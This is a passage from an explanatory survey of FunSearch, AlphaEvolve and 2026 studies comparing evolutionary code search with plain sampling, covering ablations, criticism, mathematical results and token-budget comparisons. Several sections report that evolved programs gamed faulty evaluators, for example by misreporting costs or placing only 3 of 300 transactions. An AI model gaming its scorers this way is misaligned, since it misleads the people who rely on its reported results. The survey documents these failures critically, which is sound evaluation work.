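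Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, cite the 4 successes in 140 as part of a "reproducibility crisis". That is a fair warning to anyone who plans to use the method on a new problem, but it casts no doubt on the result, because anyone can check the 512 points without repeating the search.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and searched again for the 3,003-vector set, running each variant five times. The complete system found the full set in two runs. With only one earlier program in each prompt, it did so in one run, but that difference is too small to mean much. With a single island, it never found the full set. The two most damaging changes were removing evolution, so that the model wrote every program from the starting prompt, and having the model write code that output the whole ordering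 of the vectors instead of a priority function. Neither of these variants found the full set in any run.

The researchers also tried replacing the model with StarCoder and with random code edits. No StarCoder run found the full set, but the runs still found sets large enough to beat the earlier bound. With random edits, the search stalled at least 240 vectors short of the full set, even after more than 50 million programs, although the researchers had tuned the edits so that they could produce FunSearch's best programs.

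FunSearch needed a model that writes sensible code, but a somewhat weaker one could still produce a new result. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a slower and better one because they needed so many samples, and they found their results "not too sensitive" to the choice. They did not report a test with a larger model, so it is unclear how much one would have helped.

### Davis's criticism

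DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch* (2023), by Alhussein Fawzi and Bernardino Romera Paredes, called the cap set result the first discovery on a challenging open problem in science or mathematics made with a language model. It also predicted that FunSearch would help with "society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges". Some press coverage said FunSearch had solved a famous open problem. Davis thought the excitement was unwarranted and saw essentially no reason to believe the prediction. He was right that the cap set problem remains unsolved. The paper claims only larger sets and better bounds, and notes that the new bound is still far from the upper limit.

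Davis mainly objects that FunSearch shows very little mathematical understanding in the model. In his account, the model is never given the problem it is working on. It receives two functions and writes a third, millions of times, so even a superhuman mathematician in its place could not use their abilities.

This claim is slightly too strong. In the published code, the priority function has a one-line description that mentions adding a vector to the cap set, and the procedure for building prompts appears to keep such descriptions. But the prompt leaves out the greedy algorithm, so it doesn't show the model how the program will use its function. Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree with Davis. They believe the model makes little use of the problem's context and describe it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

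The objection also counts against the competence bound. If the model understood so little of the task, much of what the system achieved must have come from selecting the model's better guesses over many rounds. The objection also suggests that a scaffold can waste a capable model's competence by giving it too narrow a question.

Critics also point to the human contribution. Marcus, in *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery*, notes that people had to write special code for each problem. Davis argues that the researchers did not have the model write the skeleton because inventing a good one is harder than inventing a priority function. The experiments partly support the critics, since results were much worse when the model had to write more of the program. However, the cap set skeleton is about the simplest greedy algorithm possible, and with its initial priority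 function it finds only 256 points. Random edits failed, which also shows that a good skeleton and evolution were not enough by themselves.

Davis was surprised that the researchers had settled for such a simple skeleton, and suggested priority functions that depend on the set built so far. According to the supplement, the researchers had already tried this for cap sets and found no improvement.

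He gives Jordan Ellenberg, the mathematician on the team, "99.99%" of the credit for the symmetry. People recognised the symmetry and saw how to use it, but they found it in a program that the loop had produced and that had already beaten the earlier bound.

Davis also doubted that the method would work on many other problems. He withdrew that doubt in 2025 in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, after FunSearch's successor had produced results on a much wider range of problems.

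### Why search for programs

A list of the 512 points in eight dimensions contains 4,096 digits, and one wrong digit can put three of them on a line. The largest admissible set would take more than five million digits to write out, far more than Codey could write in one answer, but a program of about 20 lines generates it.

Programs are also easier to improve in small steps than lists of points. Changing one entry in a list moves only that point, which usually breaks the set or makes no progress. A one-line change to a priority function can rearrange thousands of points by a consistent rule, and the skeleton then removes any conflicts. Good cap sets tend to be highly regular, so a search that makes regular changes is more likely to reach them.

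Methods that search for the objects directly did worse. The researchers ran a leading constraint solver on five admissible-set problems of increasing size, with 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each. It solved only the smallest problem without help, and the three smallest when they added restrictions that Tyrrell had designed by hand. FunSearch solved the four smallest without help, and all five when it searched only for symmetric sets. The team had also tried using reinforcement learning to search for the objects, but Alhussein Fawzi told Davis that it did not scale to large problems.

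Romera-Paredes and colleagues think that FunSearch benefits from a preference for short programs, which favours regular objects. Davis replies that shortness can't be the whole explanation. A program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility, but it would take far too long. FunSearch's time limit rules out such programs, so it searches for programs that are both short and fast. Some evidence suggests that this leads it to regular objects. Fewer than 1% of full-size admissible sets in 12 dimensions have the symmetry described above, yet all three runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one.

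FunSearch can find only sets that a short priority function and a greedy algorithm can build, and even among regular sets it can miss better ones. In nine dimensions, its best cap set had 1,082 points, which equalled the record. Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, has since constructed one with 1,104, using OpenAI's Codex for computational exploration. The new set has three layers, and the outer two are FunSearch's 512-point set in different coordinates. Holden also shows that a simple geometric construction produces this 512-point set, which nobody had found in the 50 years before FunSearch, from Hill's set of 1973. FunSearch's evaluator would have scored the 1,104-point set correctly, but the search never produced a program that builds it.

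## AlphaEvolve: evolving whole code files for mathematics and engineering

FunSearch could change only one short function, and it needed a quick evaluator. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite a whole file of code and work with tests that run for hours. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and reports new results in mathematics and savings in Google's data centres.

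### One full cycle

The user supplies a working program, which can perform poorly, and an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest of the file serves as the skeleton. The user can also add background, such as equations or a research paper.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that trains a small neural network to recognise images. A database holds earlier versions of the program with their scores. The scaffold picks one version to improve and others as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt that asks for a new idea. In the example, the current version classifies 86.2% of images correctly and an older one 79.6%. The language model can also suggest instructions for the prompt, which a second database stores and evolves in the same way as the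 programs.

The model outputs edits, each giving the lines to find and the lines to replace them with. In the example, it doubles the network from three blocks of layers to six and switches to a training method that discourages large weights. These changes belong together but are in different parts of the file, so a system that evolves a single function could not have made both. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, writes most of the edits, and the slower, stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one.

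The scaffold applies the edits and tests the new program in stages. It starts with a small, quick test and runs harder ones only on programs that do well, so a faulty program wastes little computing time. AlphaEvolve needs relatively few candidates, so a user can spend around 100 hours of computing on each. A separate call to a language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity.

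AlphaEvolve then stores promising programs and their scores in the database for use in later prompts. The database combines FunSearch's islands with a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps good programs of several kinds. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the traits that distinguish these kinds.

### Fewer samples and stronger models

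Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function, 10 to 20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time for one evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many specialised chips at once |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, background and feedback |
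| Number of scores | One | One or several |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | Stronger models give better results |

The last row matters most for the competence bound. Davis had complained that FunSearch's prompt did not describe the whole task. AlphaEvolve's prompt can, and the model can change any marked part of the program, so a stronger model has more opportunity to use its knowledge. The table can't show how much of the thousandfold drop in samples is due to better models, because the prompts, programs and problems also changed.

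### Programs that search

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems in which the goal is to find an object with some extreme property, such as the densest packing of a shape. It matched the best known object in about 75% of cases and found a better one in about 20%. Many of the objects it matched are probably impossible to improve. By Davis's count, AlphaEvolve succeeded on thirteen mathematical problems, compared with four for FunSearch.

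For many of these problems, the model wrote programs that search for the object instead of building it directly. Each program receives the best object found so far, has a fixed time to improve on it (for example, 1,000 seconds), and is scored on the quality of the best object it finds. A single call to the language model can start a search through millions of objects, far more than the model could propose one by one. Programs that make large changes tend to score highest early in the run, before programs that make fine adjustments overtake them.

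A second search loop therefore runs inside the first, and it uses no language model. Ordinary numerical search finds the record-breaking object, and the model may have been unable to predict what it would look like. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a scaffold only selects from what its model can already produce, unless "produce" includes everything the model's programs can compute.

AlphaEvolve found new results for Wei's hexagon puzzle, fitting eleven hexagons of side 1 into a hexagon of side 3.931, and twelve into one of side 3.942, where the previous best was 4. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Other gains were tiny, such as lowering an upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924 on a problem set by Paul Erdős.

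### Forty-eight multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it recursively gives 49 for 4×4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

Such a method corresponds to a way of writing a particular three-dimensional table of numbers, the tensor $T$, as a sum of simple pieces:

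$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r.$$

Each piece requires one multiplication, so a faster method is a sum with a smaller $R$. AlphaEvolve evolved a standard program that searches for these sums by gradual numerical adjustment. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and recorded both the smallest $R$ and how often the program reached it. By tracking this frequency, the evaluator can reward an improvement before any run has broken the record. It also rounded every entry to a whole or half number to make sure the method was exact.

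Press accounts could easily overstate this result. According to the white paper's abstract, it is the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years, but methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, as acknowledged in a footnote. Those methods don't correspond to a sum of the kind above and can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had reached 47, but only for arithmetic modulo 2.

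Recursion makes a small saving worthwhile. To multiply two complex matrices of size 1,024, one can treat each as a 4×4 matrix of blocks, then divide the blocks the same way, for five levels in total. This takes $48^5$, or about 255 million, multiplications instead of $49^5$, or about 282 million, a saving of about 10%. AlphaEvolve also improved the record for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes, but only matched it for 3×3 and 5×5 matrices.

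### Google's computers

Google's scheduling software, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while half of its processors are idle, the idle half goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that scores each machine with room for a job, and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. If the job would take a share $c$ of the machine's free processing power and a share $m$ of its free memory, the score is

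$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The sum of the two fractions is smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job takes the same share of both resources. A job that takes half of each scores −3, while one that takes 20% of the processing power and 80% of the memory scores −5.25.

The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and later deployed it on all its machines. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The risk was small because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job.

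AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini by an average of 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It made the core of an attention routine, a central part of most language models, run 32% faster. The evaluator for that task compared the old and new code only on random inputs, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in a chip design, but standard design software later in the process found the same saving independently.

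### Removing parts of the system

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see where the gains come from. They ran each version three times on the matrix multiplication problem and the touching spheres problem. Every removal made the results significantly worse.

In the version without evolution, every prompt contained the same starting program, so the model could never build on an earlier success. This hurt the results on both problems, as it had with FunSearch. The comparison is the clearest evidence that the gains accumulate over many rounds and don't come just from drawing many samples.

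Taking the background information out of the prompts also worsened results on both problems, so the model must have been using what it was told about the task. Davis doubted that FunSearch's model did this. On matrix multiplication, the team also let AlphaEvolve change only the function that measures error, with the rest of the program fixed. Results were worse, which suggests that part of the gain came from the larger search space.

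Using only a small model also made the matrix results worse, so AlphaEvolve's results depend on the underlying model. But this version lost both the larger model's strength and the variety of a mixture of models, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. All of these tests compare AlphaEvolve with weakened versions of itself, so they don't show how it compares with other or simpler methods, although *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

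### Sixty-seven problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev et al., 2025) gives a much fuller record of successes and failures. Two mathematicians at Google DeepMind, Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner, and two at universities, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some with known answers. They described every attempt, including those they soon gave up. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 problems, by small amounts, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

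On one problem, running AlphaEvolve for longer improved the result considerably. The problem concerns a constant known to lie between 0.8892 and 1, and finding a better example function raises the lower bound. A quick experiment with AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.8962, and two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which follow the slope of the score. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also began to use gradients within a few hours. It then combined them with other tricks and reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps.

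The team also used a *generalizer mode*, which searches for one program that works for every size of a problem and scores it on many sizes. On a problem about small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, this mode produced a general construction. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved a formula for the construction's size, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that software could check. On a different problem, the search result contradicted the answer the mathematicians expected, and they found that they had overlooked a condition in their analysis.

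Georgiev and colleagues compared two language models, one of which cost about 15 times as much as the other per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On a fairly easy problem, more samples made up for the cheaper model being weaker. Its runs needed about twice as many calls but still cost less, and they beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, extra samples were not enough in the runs they tried, and the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the expensive model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in the cheaper one, perhaps because the weaker model's ideas added variety.

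### Where it fell short

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score rises smoothly as a candidate improves. One problem asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width can all touch one another. The team scored each arrangement by how far each pair was from touching, because a count of touching pairs would score a near miss no better than a wide one. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement that was right to very high precision within two hours. Mathematicians had already proved that an exact arrangement exists, after a computation that took months.

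AlphaEvolve sometimes failed because it did not find the right idea. For one problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, a known construction gives a bound of 1.2715, but AlphaEvolve reached only about 1.21 in a few hours without hints. In another case, the team had probably chosen the wrong search space. AlphaEvolve searched functions of one smooth type and got an upper bound of 0.3216, while the record of 0.3102 seems to come from a function that is not smooth in that way.

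The evaluator caused other failures. On the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the function's integral numerically. Every time, the search produced a wildly irregular function that made the estimate inaccurate and got an impossibly high score. In a problem about how few triangles a network can contain, AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The evaluator plotted them as points, joined the points with straight lines, and gave better scores for smaller areas under the lines. The true boundary is curved, and AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines passed below it.

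The team noticed because the result was better than the proven optimum, which would not be known for an open problem. They then joined the points in a way that never went below the true curve, and the search converged to the correct answer.

AlphaEvolve also found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures, but this result is hard to interpret because the conjectures may be true. For questions like the one about spheres in 11 dimensions, it can improve only one of the two bounds. An arrangement of 593 spheres shows that at least 593 fit, but no arrangement can lower the best proven upper bound of 868.

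The researchers conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that are already within reach of current mathematics but nobody has had time to look for. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insight. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but the team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two for each.

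### What hints changed

A small hint could greatly improve AlphaEvolve's results. One problem asks for a small set of points in a finite plane of $q^2$ points, such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of $q \log q$ points. The team then reran the search and told AlphaEvolve that about $q^{3/2}$ points could be left out. For $q$ near 10,000, that is about a million points, compared with about 92,000 for $q \log q$. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and in time it matched the full figure in several different ways.

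This hint gave a target but no method. As far as one comparison can show, the system could already find these sets but had stopped searching too soon. A disappointing result from a loop is therefore weak evidence about what its model can do, because one added sentence may change that result.

In other cases, the hint supplied the missing idea. A *difference basis* is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to $n$, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible for a given $n$. AlphaEvolve could not beat the best known ratio of 2.6571 until the researchers gave it working code for a classical algebraic construction, after which it reached 2.6390. The code helped in much the same way that worked solutions help a model in training when it never succeeds by itself.

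Hints did not always lead AlphaEvolve to the best possible result. In another problem, the goal was to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose sums over evenly spaced positions never go above 2 or below −2. AlphaEvolve's sequence had 200 terms when progress began to slow. When advised to try sequences that follow a multiplication rule, AlphaEvolve reached 380 terms in the same time, but the longest possible sequence has 1,160.

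AlphaEvolve generally did much better when the person using it knew the subject. The team also had the impression that encouragement in the prompt helped, though they don't know why.

### Uses reported in 2026

In January 2026 five mathematicians published a result that began with AlphaEvolve. Quanta Magazine describes the work from their perspective, though Wagner, at DeepMind, ran the system for them. They were studying the ways to get from one ordering of a deck of cards to another, and wanted pairs of orderings for which the set of orderings in between is as complicated as possible, by a particular measure. AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines. Jordan Ellenberg, who had also worked on FunSearch, saw that it shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. When the mathematicians analysed those cases, they found that the orderings in between formed a very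 large, many-dimensional cube, which nobody had noticed in some 50 years of work on the subject. The evaluator did not test for cubes, and people recognised the pattern in the program's output, as they had with FunSearch's symmetric sets.

Most other reports of its use come from the developer. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a post from May, lists uses inside Google and by its customers, including these:

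| Use | Gain, in Google DeepMind's account |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Planning power flow in electricity grids | A neural network finds a workable solution in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Running molecular simulations on a quantum processor | Circuits with a tenth of the earlier error |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra writing to storage |
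| Delivery routes for FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year |
| Training a large model at Klarna | Twice the speed, with better quality |

The post also mentions work on safety measures for advanced AI models and includes praise from some of the customers' staff. The developer chose which successes to report, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails on a new problem. The gains are plausible because most of these tasks have a result that a program can measure, such as a speed, a distance or an error rate.

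Businesses can now use AlphaEvolve through Google Cloud, whose *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends it for problems where the user already has correct code and wants it to do better on a measurable target. Choosing that target can take most of the effort. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a mathematics problem in a few hours or less, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

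## How much evolution adds over plain sampling

AlphaEvolve's developers compared it only with weakened versions of itself. A better test of evolution is to compare it with a much simpler method that uses the same model, prompt and budget, but few developers ran such a test. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

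Several groups made such comparisons in 2026. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used open systems modelled on it. One is OpenEvolve, which copies AlphaEvolve's islands and its archive of varied programs. Another is ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI designed to need fewer samples. It favours parent programs that score well but have few offspring, rejects near-copies before running them, and learns during the search which of several language models to call (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, *ShinkaEvolve*, 2025). It needed only 150 samples to beat AlphaEvolve's result on one test problem, packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

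### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two methods that each fit in one file of code. The first samples about 2,000 programs independently from one prompt and keeps the best. The second works in generations of 20 programs. Its prompt includes three programs from the previous generation with their scores, picked at random from those that ran without an error. After ten generations it restarts from scratch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search.

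The comparison covered nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and the same plain task description, with a budget of $20 per problem, which paid for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve. The table shows six of the nine.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples shown earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
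| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Every method found the same answer on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five and lost on two, and it beat the second baseline on three and lost on four. Showing the model earlier programs that worked seems to have helped, but the rest of ShinkaEvolve added no visible benefit.

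The comparison uses only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, but the team was not hostile to ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, Lange helped with the runs, and the team adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults did worse than the baselines.

Gideoni and colleagues expect the same result at much larger budgets. The sphere problem gives some reason to doubt this, since no method came near the 593 spheres that AlphaEvolve found, probably with far more computing and background knowledge.

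### A better formulation

The uncertainty inequality concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. For a certain class of functions, the product $A(f)A(\hat f)$ cannot fall below some constant $C$, whose value nobody knows. Any function in the class gives an upper bound on $C$, so a search for functions with a smaller product can lower the bound.

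Mathematicians had searched among functions of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{n} \alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\,e^{-\pi x^2},$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are standard polynomials. These functions equal their own Fourier transforms, so the bound is simply $A(f)^2$. Using only the first four terms, mathematicians had reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept the four terms and reached 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines got the same figure, which suggests that four terms allow nothing better.

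Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation by hand. They allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials, because the largest coefficients cause numerical errors (the leading coefficient of the eighth is $2^{28}$, or about 268 million). With the same $20, every method reached a bound of 0.3482. Search alone had lowered the bound by about 0.0002, and the new formulation lowered it by another 0.0039.

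No language model could have found the better bound under the old formulation, because the evaluator accepted only four-term functions. People had set this limit on the search space. Most of the improvement in FunSearch's best bound on cap sets also came from researchers redesigning the search space.

Gideoni and colleagues also made three other problems harder by restricting what a solution could look like. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, for example, all three methods stopped at 2.514. But such ceilings don't explain the result on the sphere problem, where the methods stopped far below a solution that their search space contained.

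### Hints and examples

ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing contains expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre and smaller ones at the edges. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the task. The same advice made both baselines slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that it was written to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Three runs are too few to measure the effect well, but the results suggest that comparing systems that use different prompts can mislead.

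Code in the prompt can have an even stronger influence. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, traced which parts of a prompt most affect the program a model writes. The example program and the instruction to refine it or try something new mattered most, and the example's score hardly mattered. They then built a very simple search that edits one program at a time and gave it strong algorithms written by people. It had the best average rank in five of six settings against six other systems, including ShinkaEvolve. The other systems started from a program that guesses at random, so the result mainly shows the value of good starting code.

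A poor starting program can limit a search. On the problem of sums and differences, the usual starting program considers only whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and contain far larger numbers. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reached about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score with this program. It reached 99% after three changes: removing the program, mentioning large sparse sets in the prompt, and switching to another model.

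### Picking winners by luck

Gideoni and colleagues also used the search methods to design agent scaffolds. Each design could make up to ten calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to answer a question from the AIME mathematics competition. The searches scored designs on the 30 questions from 2024, running each question three times. On the 2025 questions, the accuracy of the winning designs fell by more than 10%. The accuracy of a hand-designed majority vote fell by only about 5%, and it did better than every design the searches chose.

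The 2025 questions were probably harder, but most of the extra loss came from noisy scores. The team estimates that reducing the random error in a score to half a percentage point would take more than 60 repeats of each question. With three repeats, the error is over two points. If 50 equally good designs are scored this way, the highest score will average about five points above that design's true accuracy. A search that keeps the highest-scoring design therefore tends to keep one whose score was raised by chance.

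The remedy was to retest the most promising designs with more repeats. Independent sampling then found a design about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. A better search algorithm would not have helped much in the first experiment, because the evaluator's scores did not show which designs were better.

### One run or forty

Search also involves luck, and most studies report only one to three runs of each system. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research ran three systems 40 times on each of five tasks, for 200 rounds per run. The systems, all using GPT-5 mini, were OpenEvolve and two newer ones, EvoX and AdaEvolve, which adjust their own search rules as they go.

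Some rankings changed with the number of runs. This happened on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place 11 points in a triangle of area 1 so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AdaEvolve did best on average in a single run, with 0.0304 against 0.0296 for EvoX. EvoX led narrowly when each system kept the best of 40 runs, with 0.0352 against 0.0350.

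On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between data centres, EvoX went from last place to first. The group later found that a top-scoring EvoX program on this task had misreported its costs, so the rise may not be real.

The best way to divide a fixed number of candidates among runs also varied. With about 800 candidates on a task about serving requests to language models, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones, although the scores on that task were almost equal. These results weaken any ranking based on single runs, including the one by Gideoni and colleagues.

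### Paying by the token

In their second study, reported in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens each candidate uses. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to be edited and part of the archive, and both grow during a run. Each evolutionary candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the system and task. An independent sample, whose prompt contains only the task description, used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of candidates therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

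The researchers drew 8,000 independent samples for each task. They excluded programs that had exploited faults in the evaluators, such as a scheduler that placed only 3 of 300 transactions, and then compared the best scores from sampling with those from three evolutionary systems at equal token use. The table shows how far ahead the evolutionary systems were.

| Task | Lead with GPT-5 mini | Lead with a second model |
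|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | 53% to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | 15% to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Serving model requests | About 0% | 6% to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution led plain sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's apparent advantage is often an accounting artefact.

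Their own figures only partly support this. Counting tokens instead of candidates reduced the average lead from 9% to 7%, and most of the leads were already small. Sampling had nearly stopped improving, so extra samples made little difference. The last doubling of the sample count added nothing on circle packing and at most 3.6% on any task.

A 4% lead is very large for anyone trying to set a record in packing 26 circles, since AlphaEvolve's packing beat the previous record by 0.07%.

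The comparison also stopped when the samples ran out, about a fifth of the way through the material from the evolutionary runs. Evolution's scores were still rising then, so its final lead would probably have been larger. The results with Gemini 2.5 Flash show that the gain from evolution also depends on the model, since evolution gained little on Cloudcast with one model and more than 50% with another.

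### Why the Heilbronn problem rewards editing

Oved and colleagues attribute the Heilbronn result to a long path of improvement, on which edits to a good program keep making it better. A simple calculation shows why the length matters. Suppose that each improvement has a 1-in-100 chance of appearing in an attempt, and that an evolutionary attempt uses as much compute as six independent samples. If a good program needs only one improvement, sampling takes 100 samples on average, and evolution takes the equivalent of 600. If it needs two, sampling takes 10,000 and evolution the equivalent of 1,200. If it needs three, sampling takes a million and evolution the equivalent of 1,800.

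The geometry probably makes the path long. Eleven points form 165 triangles, and the score depends only on the smallest. Moving a point to enlarge that triangle can shrink another, so a program has to balance many triangles at once. Working programs are also rarer. Only 1,612 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 8,000 independent attempts at this problem were valid, compared with 5,988 for circle packing. An edit to a working program can keep the parts that already work.

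The earlier $20 comparison fits this explanation. Independent samples reached only 0.0334 on the Heilbronn problem, while the baseline that showed the model previous programs matched AlphaEvolve's 0.0365.

### Which parts of evolution help

Beck and colleagues isolated the effect of building on the best program by comparing two methods that ask a model to edit a program. Repeated sampling always starts from the original program, while "Hill Sampling" starts from the best one found so far. Hill Sampling did clearly better on circle packing and produced the best single result on Erdős's problem, but the two methods were about equal on sums and differences. On Erdős's problem, an open model with 24 billion parameters reached 0.380898 after about 36,000 samples, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923.

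The team then added other features of evolutionary systems, including separate populations, several parent programs and rewards for variety. None gave a significant improvement on Erdős's problem, the one where they tested these features most fully.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) found much the same in a larger study, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They tested 30 search designs on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million samples. The baseline always edited the best program so far. Some designs beat it on particular problems, but none was significantly better overall after correction for the number of designs tested. The full OpenEvolve design ranked last.

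Starting several designs at once and dropping those that were behind at fixed checkpoints raised the average score from 84.35% to 85.75% with the same number of samples.

Other results favour more elaborate searches. In Lange and colleagues' own tests, always editing the best program worked well at first but soon stalled, and ShinkaEvolve's method of choosing parents overtook it. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), evolved programs for dividing up a mobile network's capacity kept improving over 64 candidates, while prompting alone gained little after the first few, though the test counted candidates rather than tokens.

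Luo, Huang and colleagues (*SEAEVO*, 2026) added a plain-language record of the strategies tried so far to OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. They report an average gain of 20.6% on four computer-systems tasks, with three runs per setting. This figure needs checking, because Oved and colleagues found that the evaluators for two of these tasks, transaction scheduling and request serving, accept programs that skip most of the work.

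The case for editing good programs is therefore much stronger than the case for islands and archives, though they may still be worthwhile in long searches. FunSearch did much worse with a single island, in runs of up to millions of programs.

### Models that are good at improving things

If a loop depends on editing earlier solutions, a model's first attempts may not predict how well it will do. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through the same evolutionary search on eight tasks. Models with better first attempts tended to finish higher, but some models with similar first attempts had very different final results. When searching for the shortest route through 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral-7B started out about equal. Gemini's routes kept improving as they became more alike, while Mistral's remained very varied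 and stopped improving.

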